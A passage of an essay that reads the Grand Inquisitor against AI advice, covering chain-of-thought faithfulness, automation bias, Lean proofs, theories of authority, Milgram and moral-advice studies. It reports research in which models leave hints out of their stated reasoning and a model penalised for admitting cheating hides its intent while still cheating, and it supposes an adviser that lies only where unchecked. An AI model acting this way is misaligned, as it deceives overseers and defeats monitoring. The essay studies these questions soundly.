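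The Inquisitor's theory has no counterpart to inherent complexity, because his hundred thousand rulers always know what they are hiding. The developers of a large AI model can read every number in it and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. If they governed by its advice, they would be following a mystery themselves. No defector could reveal the reasons behind the advice, and a ruler who wanted to explain his decisions honestly might only be able to repeat it.

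### Does a model's reasoning show what drives its answer?

The obvious remedy is to ask the system. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Researchers call this a chain of thought and have tested whether it reflects what produces the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it,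 so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Research on the inner workings of models has found similar gaps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned this explanation from human writing, separately from the method it used to add.

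People, too, can misidentify the reasons for their own choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position had mattered.

A model's written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR gave models clues that took real work to decode, and the models almost always revealed in their reasoning that they were using them. This is encouraging for catching a model that is carrying out a complicated plan, but less so for detecting whether a simple bias changed a judgement about a prisoner or a loan.

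Developers can also spoil this evidence by trying to improve it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks and wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. When they penalised it heavily for writing this, it learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning but kept cheating. All these results come from models of 2025 or earlier, and the percentages will differ for newer ones. The problem Baker and colleagues found is likely to last, because any training that rewards acceptable-looking reasoning can encourage a model to produce it whether or not it is true.

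### Do explanations improve people's judgement?

Even a truthful explanation helps only if it lets people tell good advice from bad. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. They did no better with explanations than when the AI showed only how confident it was.

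Studies of chatbots have found much the same. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in language models' answers, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This is unfortunate, given Chen's finding that the less honest reasoning was longer. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

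An explanation can therefore stop people from questioning a claim, just as a mystery can, even though it seems to make the claim clear. In Decoding the Gurus' *Interview with Thi Nguyen, a Gurometer's Guru* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen discusses the related danger of someone setting out to produce the pleasant feeling of sudden insight without caring whether the insight is real. Sperber's guru leaves his readers feeling that they have not understood enough to object, whereas the talk Nguyen describes makes people feel that they already understand and can stop asking.

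Some explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. For difficult mazes, highlighting the AI's route reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted, because following a marked line is far quicker than solving the maze. For easy mazes it made little difference. The explanations helped when they made the answer easier to check. A paragraph about why a defendant is likely to reoffend doesn't help in this way, because it gives the reader no easy way to check the prediction.

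### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Mathematics has gone furthest in making answers checkable. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician, or an AI, can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can test every step. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof that the kernel accepts is valid no matter who wrote it or why, even if it came from a deceptive system.

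People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, for example, so a careless statement involving division may not mean what a mathematician would expect. They also have to check that the author has not slipped in an extra assumption. But a theorem that takes a page to state may have a proof of many thousands of lines, and someone who can read the page can know that the theorem is true without reading the proof or understanding why it works.

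By the summer of 2026 this was no longer hypothetical, because AI systems had solved important open problems in several fields, and companies had released Lean versions of some of the proofs. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, responded with a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reports that it had over 7,000 signatures a week later.

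The medallists object that companies treat solutions as a benchmark, though they do not deny that AI can solve the problems, the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reports in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). In their view, solving a problem is only a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and a rough sign of having reached it. A person who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea, which others then discussed and simplified, sometimes over decades, until students could learn it. A machine that produces true-or-false verdicts ever faster may break this link between solutions and understanding and destroy the conditions in which ideas grow. The medallists argue that even a correct and original idea from an AI will not come alive unless mathematicians develop it and connect it with the rest of the subject.

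Collas (2026) quotes a 1994 essay by William Thurston, a Fields medallist: "What we are producing is human understanding." Thurston also discussed the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. He thought that few of the people who were unhappy with the proof doubted the result, and that they wanted to know why it was true.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in his reply on Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". What counts as understanding, and even as a proof, has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, already fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He expects that interpreting what an AI produces may take many mathematicians working together. He makes a good case about proof, but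 his example is less helpful on understanding. The mathematicians who wrote the classification understood their own parts as they wrote them, whereas an AI may produce a proof before anyone understands any of it.

Some authors seem not to mind that they do not understand their own papers. In *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), the mathematician Sang-il Oum says that more and more papers come from people outside mathematics who used an AI to find, say, a counterexample to a small problem and do not understand what they are submitting.

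Reassuringly, though, a mystery does not demand obedience when people can check that it is true without understanding why. Even if nobody can explain a theorem checked in Lean, people do not have to take it on trust from anyone. They miss an insight they would have liked to have, but they can still reject the theorem, and would do so if Lean's kernel rejected the proof.

No computer program can check most of what a ruler decides. Suppose an AI advises a government to close a hospital, release a prisoner or start a war. Nobody can write a test for whether the decision is right, partly because people disagree about what would make it right. Events may show that it turned out badly, but not what would have happened otherwise. Other things can be checked in part or after a delay. Running software on test cases catches some faults and misses others, and a weather forecast can be compared with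 the next day's weather. The Inquisitor's central promise is the hardest to check, because his subjects die expecting heaven and none of them can return to report that they found nothing there.

### Is all expertise a mystery to outsiders?

Someone might object that this makes mystery too common to be sinister. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argues that almost everyone depends on experts whose reasons they could not follow even if they heard them. The experts depend on one another just as much. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how long certain particles take to decay. None of them could have done all the work alone, and some did not know how others had arrived at their part of it. If only people who understood the whole argument could know the result, nobody knew it. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to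 think for oneself.

Hardwig is right that not understanding is no disgrace, and that a society in which people believed only what they could check would know very little. But a physicist who trusts a colleague's figures correctly believes that the colleague has good reasons for them. Somebody understands each part of the work, and other specialists could examine it. The Inquisitor's subjects wrongly believe that their rulers have good reasons to believe in the heaven they promise. They also trust those rulers to decide whom they may marry, while Hardwig's readers trust physicists only about physics.

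The two cases can look identical from the outside, so people need a way to tell them apart. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose sensibly between two experts who disagree, and found five kinds of evidence she could use without becoming an expert herself.

| Evidence a novice can use | If the expert exceeds every human |
|---|---|
| How well each expert argues and answers the other | Fails on its own, because skill in argument may outrun people's ability to spot a bad one |
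| Whether other experts agree | Fails if the others are copies or close relatives of the same system |
| What qualified judges think of the experts, including credentials | Fails wherever no human is able to mark the exam |
| Each expert's interests and biases | Partly survives: people can find out who built the system and who profits, but not easily what it is aiming at |
| Each expert's past record | Survives where outsiders can see the results |

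Agreement among advisers is weaker evidence when their judgments are not independent. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. Once a novice has heard the guru, hearing a thousand followers adds no evidence, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. Suppose the novice thinks a claim is as likely true as false, and each adviser is right 80 percent of the time. After one adviser endorses the claim, she should be 80 percent sure. If a second adviser agrees, and makes mistakes independently of the first, she should be 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 percent, sure. If the second is an exact copy that repeats the first one's answer, she should still be only 80 percent sure, however many copies agree. Different companies' AI models are not exact copies, but they learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement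 among separate experts.

The test of argument may work better than it seems to if two systems argue against each other. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without debate. However, the debate worked partly because the debaters could quote from the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, which served as something like a kernel. The debaters were also far from exceeding every human in ability.

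Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be the novice's best evidence. Most people can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but when he predicts an eclipse, anyone can look up on the day. The novice only has to wait, so this test works even when the expert is far cleverer than she is. But a record is evidence only about the kinds of question it covers. An adviser that had been right about a thousand eclipses or theorems could still be wrong or dishonest about how a country should live. If it told the truth whenever people could check and lied only when they could not, its record would be the same as an honest adviser's.

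People can narrow this gap by also asking the adviser questions that look uncheckable but whose answers they already know. This works only if the adviser cannot tell which questions those are, and an adviser much more capable than they are might well be able to tell.

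## What does authority add, and when do people defer to AI?

Authority, the Inquisitor's third power, lets a ruler give orders without having to persuade people each time. Similarly, an adviser whose answers nobody can check depends on people taking its word.

### The sword and the confessional

In the Inquisitor's speech, authority has a public side and a private side. The public side is Caesar's sword. The Inquisitor says that mankind has always tried to organise a universal state, and that conquerors such as Timur and Genghis Khan unknowingly expressed this craving. He says Christ would have given everyone "universal peace" if he had taken the sword.

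In private, the rulers exercise authority through confession, where they will have "an answer for all". People will love them as children would, because they allow sin. In Catholic confession, a priest forgives sins that a person has already committed and repents of. The Inquisitor instead permits sins in advance, as long as people ask, so having permission matters more under his rule than whether the act is wrong.

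The church needs force to rule consciences, because a confessor's answer relieves a person of doubt only while no equally trusted confessor gives a different one, and a ruler with an army can silence the others. This may be how taking Caesar's sword would win consciences, which the Inquisitor never explains.

The earlier illustration about bread can show what authority adds. There, a person obeys when p(B − O) > c, so the ruler must have something to withhold and a good chance of catching her. Now suppose she also believes that she ought to obey, and that disobeying would burden her with guilt worth d. She obeys when

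p(B − O) + d > c.

A leverage of 5 is not enough for a ruler to get her to do something that leaves her 20 worse off. If d is 25, she does it even if nobody is watching and nobody can cut off her bread, so he doesn't need a new gift or wonder for each order.

The psychologist Tom Tyler found evidence of something like d in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding and littering. People who considered the police and courts legitimate said they broke the law less often, and legitimacy mattered more than their perceived risk of being caught. Tyler relied on self-reports, and the offences were mostly minor. People's sense of legitimacy also depended heavily on fair treatment, including a chance to put their side of the case, which the Inquisitor denies his subjects even though he lets them confess.

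### From wonder-worker to office

The German sociologist Max Weber mentioned the Inquisitor in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), while discussing whether good ends can justify bad means. In the same lecture, he distinguished three grounds on which people accept a ruler's commands as legitimate: custom, the law that gives an official his powers, and the belief that a particular person has an extraordinary gift, which Weber called charisma.

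A charismatic ruler has to keep proving himself. In *Economy and Society*, Weber gives the example of the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after floods or droughts because they suggested that heaven had abandoned him. A prophet whose wonders stop will lose his followers. For the movement to survive even a successful prophet's death, his followers must turn his gift into a tradition or an office. Weber thought the Catholic Church had done this very thoroughly, because ordination gives a priest his powers whatever his personal qualities.

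Christ on the cathedral steps has charisma in Weber's sense, while the Inquisitor's authority comes from his office. The Inquisitor performs no wonders, but the Seville crowd makes way when he points. Weber's theory also helps explain why he insists that Christ may not add to his original words, because a founder who came back could overrule everyone who holds office in his name.

The Inquisitor lists miracle and authority together, but on Weber's account miracle mainly wins the first followers, while authority mainly keeps their descendants. Something similar could happen with AI. A company whose system keeps solving famous problems is still proving itself. But suppose a government then requires its caseworkers to justify in writing any departure from the system's recommendations, but not decisions to follow them. The caseworkers would soon defer to the system out of habit, and they could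 keep doing so even if it stopped solving famous problems.

Weber was explaining why people regard a ruler as legitimate, and he left open whether they are right to.

### Why authority should not need a stake

In her essay *What Is Authority?*, the political thinker Hannah Arendt defined authority as excluding both force and persuasion. She argued that a ruler who has to use force has already lost his authority, and that one who tries to persuade people has set it aside, because argument treats them as equals. She later gave the example of a father, who can lose his authority by beating his child or by arguing with him.

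The Inquisitor burned nearly a hundred people the day before his speech, so by this definition he seems to have little authority. He could answer that he uses force only on heretics, over whom his authority has failed, and that everyone else obeys him willingly. But Ivan says the crowd trembles, and when there is a stake in the square, it is hard for anyone, perhaps even the Inquisitor, to tell whether people obey out of respect or fear.

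In Arendt's account, the Church inherited the Roman idea of authority and added an afterlife of rewards and punishments, which she traced to Plato. This strengthened the Church, but it also meant that for centuries its authority included the threat of violence. The Inquisitor believes in neither heaven nor hell, but he finds both useful.

The Inquisitor argues with Christ, his prisoner, for much of the night, but never offers the same arguments to the people he rules. Arendt held that persuasion presupposes equality, so by her standard he treats only Christ as an equal.

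In *On Revolution* (1963), Arendt contrasted Christ's compassion for one suffering person at a time with the Inquisitor's pity for the weak as a mass. She argued that someone who feels this kind of pity has an interest in there being weak people to feel sorry for. A ruler who justifies his authority by his subjects' weakness has a reason to keep them weak.

### When obeying helps the person who obeys

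The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave what may be the best defence of deference in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. For example, a patient who wants to get well will usually do better taking the dose her doctor prescribes than calculating her own. The doctor should base the instruction on the patient's reasons, not the doctor's convenience. The patient should then follow it in place of her own weighing of those reasons, rather than treat it as one more opinion to consider.

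A calculation shows why Raz thought an authority's judgement had to replace a person's own. Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time, the person is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 percent of questions, and the adviser will be right in about 79 percent of those disagreements. If she follows the adviser only when it agrees with her, she stays at 70 percent. If she overrules it in a random half of their disagreements, she reaches 80 percent, and she reaches 90 percent only if she always defers.

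She could do even better if she could recognise the adviser's mistakes. Raz allowed for this by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the answer is clearly wrong, even if the error is small. But an error of several thousand may go unnoticed until somebody redoes the sum. A person can reject clear mistakes and still keep the advantages of deference.

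On Raz's account, authority can vary by person and subject. A government may have authority over most people about the safety of medicines but none over an expert pharmacologist, who knows more about them than the officials do. The Inquisitor claims the same authority over everybody on every subject, from food to marriage. Raz also held that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, and choosing whom to marry is a plausible example. The Inquisitor says people want to be happy and will be happier if they obey, which sounds as if it could pass Raz's test. But the test takes people's own reasons as they are, while the Inquisitor's subjects obey partly for the sake of a heaven that he thinks does not exist.

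Arendt's remark about pity brings out a weakness in Raz's test. Suppose the woman in the example defers for years, gets out of practice, and ends up right only half the time. The adviser is now right in 90 percent of their disagreements, so deferring has strengthened the case for deferring. There is some evidence that skilled people lose ability in this way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22 percent. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the same time.

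### Knowing better is not a right to rule

Even if the Inquisitor knows better than his subjects how they should live, the philosopher David Estlund would deny that this entitles him to rule them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but he denies that those people may therefore command the rest. In his view, power over others must be justified in terms that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people can disagree about who is wise.

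Estlund thinks authority can exist without agreement. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who tells a passenger to help with the injured may have authority over him even if he refuses to accept it, because refusing would be wrong. The Inquisitor could say that human weakness is an emergency of this kind. But the emergency after the crash ends when the ambulances arrive, and the passenger can see the injured for himself, whereas the Inquisitor's emergency never ends and people have only his word that it exists.

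People's consent is a poor basis for the Inquisitor's authority because it was based on a lie. He could also say that they consented by giving the Church their freedom, but they did so without knowing whom the Church serves.

Disagreement among experts makes an AI's claim to rule even harder to justify. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program for giving doctors ethical advice. A medical ethicist trained it by rating possible responses to cases, such as a patient refusing treatment, against four moral duties. The program needed one definite answer for every case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could predict what its trainer would say. Even if its predictions became more accurate, a patient could still reasonably ask why that ethicist's opinion should settle the matter.

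### What Milgram's volunteers did

These theories are about when people should obey, or why they think they should, while the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far they would go. In experiments that began at Yale in 1961, volunteers thought they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, using a row of switches marked in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. If a volunteer objected, the experimenter told him to continue, using up to four increasingly firm phrases.

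| Version of the experiment | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Victim in the next room pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | About one in five |
| Another apparent volunteer, not the scientist, suggests raising the shocks | 4 of 20 |
| Two fellow "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0 of 20 |

The last row supports the idea that the confessional needs the sword. As soon as two equal authorities disagreed, nobody obeyed to the end.

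Milgram thought that his volunteers had entered an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as the instrument of somebody else's wishes and stops feeling responsible. The Inquisitor offers something similar when he promises to take the punishment for other people's sins. But many of the volunteers sweated, trembled and protested as they went on, showing the kind of agony that the Inquisitor promises to relieve. They obeyed without deferring, because they had not adopted the experimenter's judgement that it was all right to continue. The results may also exaggerate how willing people were to do harm, because Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) found in Milgram's unpublished records that volunteers who fully believed the shocks were real were less likely to obey.

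Other psychologists think that the volunteers who continued believed in what they were doing. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), argue that people follow an authority when they identify with its cause, a view known as "engaged followership". They draw on their own experiment, in which they randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners and led neither side. The men did not simply conform to their roles. The prisoners came to identify with one another and successfully challenged the guards, although a group later plotted to set up a much harsher regime. *Shock Treatment* applies the same idea to Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the Nazi death camps and whom Arendt had portrayed as an ordinary bureaucrat. More recent historians describe him as a committed man who knew what he was doing, as did his prosecutor, who spoke of his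 "extraordinary zeal and initiative".

Milgram's fourth phrase, "You have no other choice, you must go on", also gives this account some support. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment for a 2009 paper, every volunteer who heard that phrase refused to continue. Appeals to the needs of the experiment worked better than a bare order, roughly as Arendt would have expected.

Direct tests have given less clear results. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, gave people an online task modelled on Milgram's. In two studies, those who thought they were helping neuroscience went on longer than those who thought they were helping social science. A third study did not reproduce the difference. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* raises stronger objections. In Milgram's best-known version, experts judged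 that volunteers would identify more with the victim than with the experimenter, yet obedience was among the highest he recorded. In another study, people obeyed just as much when they thought the experiment was a commercial marketing test, which is not a noble cause.

If people obey because they have stopped feeling responsible, a ruler like the Inquisitor can keep ruling them after they lose faith in his cause, as long as he takes responsibility for everything. But if they obey because they share his cause, he would lose them when they learned his secret, since the crowd that watched the burnings thought it was honouring God.

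### Would people take moral advice from an AI?

A confessor with "an answer for all" needs people to like his answers, and many people like an AI's answers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong. Without knowing who had written the explanations, participants rated those by OpenAI's GPT-4 above those by humans. However, the human explanations were written by undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that participants were responding to the AI's writing style.

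Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with advice from an expert ethicist. The expert was Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. On average, they considered the AI's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Only the ratings for nuance showed no significant difference, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution because the column's dilemmas are so difficult. The ratings show which advice people preferred to read, but not whether they would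 act on it.

None of these raters knew which advice came from an AI, but people who consult a chatbot do. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested how much that matters. They too used Appiah's column, and gave GPT-4 a sample of his writing to imitate to reduce the effect of style. In a pilot study that concealed the source, people chose the AI's advice 57 percent of the time. The 11 academics and clergy who made this choice as ethics experts preferred the AI's advice 55.5 percent of the time, but there were too few to rule out chance. The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups.

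| What participants saw | Preferred the human expert |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the sources named | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the sources hidden | 46.3% |

Most people said they did not want ethical advice from an AI, but this resistance largely disappeared once people had read some. The first two rows are not perfectly comparable, though, because the first group said whom they would like advice from if the dilemma were theirs, while the others said which advice would be more useful to the reader who had written in. Someone may find the AI's answer more useful and still want to talk to a person. The last two groups answered the same question, and naming the sources changed the result by only about 7 points.

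If Meincke and colleagues are right, opinion polls in which people say they would never let a machine guide their conscience poorly predict how they will respond when a machine gives them a good answer. But the study's participants could read the reasons and compare them with someone else's, so they were judging an argument, whereas the Inquisitor wants people to accept the answer because of who gives it.

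An AI could also help people with moral questions without answering them. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some scholars think such systems should question people's assumptions and help them reason for themselves, instead of acting as moral arbiters.

### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

People show automation bias when they rely too much on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into acting on wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The cleanest measure, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes from an earlier review, counts only cases in which a person first reached the right answer and then dropped it for the machine's wrong one.

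Expertise does not prevent people from deferring to AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time on their own, but their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI did not remove the effect.

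One reason people let an AI's errors through is the effort of correcting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that people relied on machines more when hurried in some studies, and less in others.

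People can show extreme deference in an emergency. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it lose its way. They had little time, and nobody else was telling them where to go.

People often make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed wrong advice at a rate of 9.0 percent and the cadets at a rate of 3.9 percent, and both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets' training or experience may have protected them from bad advice, but it did not seem to make them more willing to accept good advice. Berkeley Dietvorst and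 colleagues (2015) found one reason people reject an algorithm's advice. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human.

By Raz's reasoning, both mistakes are failures of deference, and rejecting advice is a worse mistake the more reliable the adviser is. Telling people to trust AI less would therefore reduce one mistake and increase the other. *Trusting the Tool* mentions a more selective remedy, having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This reduces over-reliance, perhaps because people notice when they disagree with the machine. It would also slow the loss of skill, since they would still be practising.

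People seem most likely to resist deferring to AI when they are asked about machines in general, when the question is moral, or when they have just seen a machine fail. They are more likely to defer when the answer is already in front of them and checking it would take work. A ruler who understood this would have an AI fill in the form and give people a box to tick if they objected, rather than ask whether they wanted an AI to decide for them.

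### People who ask Claude what is right

People in experiments are given advice they may not have wanted, but in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied people who had gone to an AI themselves. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used AI models to rate each conversation and summarise groups of similar ones. Over 95 percent of the model's ratings that were checked fell within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic and were therefore studying their employer's product.

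They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, even the lower rate would mean 10,000 cases. With milder cases included, the rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent in those about software.

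The cases involving moral judgement resemble the Inquisitor's confessional. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude confidently judged people it had heard about only from the user, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic", and sometimes told users to leave them. In the conversations the researchers flagged, nearly all the users had asked for such verdicts, and few disputed them. Other users had Claude write their messages to partners and relatives word for word. Some regretted it afterwards, and the phrase "it wasn't me" appears in one summary.

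Sharma and colleagues also looked for what they call authority projection, in which users treat the AI as an authority over them. Most commonly, users treated it as an expert or mentor. Some called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions, and a smaller number addressed it as a divine being. This was rare, and some of it was role play or a joke in computer code. They also found users who made Claude call them "Master", which the Inquisitor's theory would not predict.

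The researchers do not consider deference harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors. They ask whether it leads someone away from the truth or from her own values, a test much like Raz's. They found no conversation in the December sample in which a user clearly adopted a moral judgement that was not her own. But such a user might never notice or come back to say so, and the researchers could see only one conversation at a time.

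Users gave above-average approval to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind, in a separate set that they had chosen to rate. Approval was lower when users showed signs of regretting what they had done. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the higher ratings may reflect the weakness of judging an AI by people's immediate reactions, or "a robust human desire to defer". The second explanation would support the Inquisitor's view of people, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. People who ask for a verdict will probably be satisfied when they get one, and those who prefer to make up their own minds do not ask. Wanting an answer about one quarrel also does not show that someone wants others to answer everything for them.

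These ratings matter because developers have often used people's approval to train models. The researchers tested one scoring model of the kind developers use in training on requests designed to elicit problematic answers. At least in that test, choosing the answers it scored highest made Claude neither much more nor much less likely to act as a confessor by taking over a person's judgement.

### Rome warns against a new authority

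Some of the plainest warnings against handing over judgement to AI have come from the Catholic Church, which Dostoevsky's Inquisitor serves. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and moral philosopher who advises the Vatican on AI, warns that people may unintentionally set up "a new, lifeless authority". He considers it morally unacceptable to delegate too many critical decisions to AI systems, and says that no machine should decide to kill someone or take away a person's liberty. He would ban developing superintelligence without clear public consent and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. He also wants people to have a right to live without AI.

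Benanti argues partly that no algorithm can have a soul. That may be a reason not to grant machines authority, but it doesn't show that people won't grant it. The people who followed the robot through the smoke did not need to think it had a soul. Benanti's demand for consent is closer to Estlund's argument and does not depend on religious belief.

Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, which the Vatican published on 25 May 2026 as *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*. Leo regards AI as neither evil in itself nor morally neutral. He worries that AI is controlled by private companies with more resources than many governments, which makes it hard to direct towards the common good, and he calls for regulation.

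Leo's central point about delegating judgement is that AI cannot replace what is valuable about human beings, and that treating it as God would be idolatry. The bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick discusses this in The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* and quotes a founder of AGI House, a shared home for AI developers in Silicon Valley, who said that AI "displaces God". Kaebnick replies with a puzzle from Plato about whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. Believers can answer that God and goodness are inseparable. Nobody can say that of an AI, which could easily choose something bad, so people must keep judging its choices by some other standard. He concludes that "blind acceptance is dangerous", which is nearly the opposite of the Inquisitor's instruction to follow a mystery blindly.

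Leo also argued in a way the Inquisitor would not have chosen. In *How I Learned to Fear AI* (2026), an essay in the magazine Public Books, the literary scholar John Plotz admits that he expected to dislike the encyclical but was won over, partly because Leo did not claim to be infallible and relied on "words and words alone". Arendt would have called that persuasion, because Leo addressed everyone of goodwill, most of whom have no duty to obey him.

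Catholics are in a different position, because the Second Vatican Council taught in 1964 that they owe the Pope's official teaching a "religious submission of mind and will" even when he is not claiming to be infallible. Leo may give reasons, but under Church teaching this duty does not depend on whether Catholics find them convincing.

People were already debating this question when Dostoevsky wrote. The First Vatican Council had declared in 1870 that the Pope is infallible when he formally defines a doctrine for the whole Church. In 1874 the British politician William Gladstone charged that nobody could now become a Catholic without giving up his moral and mental freedom. Dostoevsky makes much the same accusation through the Inquisitor. John Henry Newman, an English convert who later became a cardinal, replied to Gladstone the next year that if he had to bring religion into an after-dinner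 toast, he would drink to the Pope, but to conscience first. In November 2025, Leo XIV named Newman a Doctor of the Church, a title that Rome reserves for its most valued teachers.

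## Does the novel itself reject miracle, mystery and authority?

The characters Dostoevsky most clearly wants readers to admire rely on miracle, mystery and authority. When Alyosha protests that the Inquisitor knows nothing of the Orthodox idea of freedom, he is living in an Orthodox monastery, in the cell of the monk Zosima, whose followers give up their own will to him. Many readers nevertheless take the Inquisitor's chapter as a plain condemnation of all three. The Trinity Foundation, a Protestant publisher, wrote in a 1988 editor's note that Dostoevsky had condensed a whole perversion of Christianity into those three words.

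### The elder and the novice's will

In Book I, chapter 5, the narrator explains that an elder is a monk who takes "your soul, your will, into his soul and his will". A novice chooses his elder, then voluntarily submits to him completely and confesses everything to him, hoping that a lifetime of obedience will bring him perfect freedom from himself.

The Inquisitor makes almost the same promise. He says the Church will persuade people that they can become free only by giving up their freedom and submitting to its rule. He then asks whether this will be true or a lie, and answers only that people will be convinced it is true.

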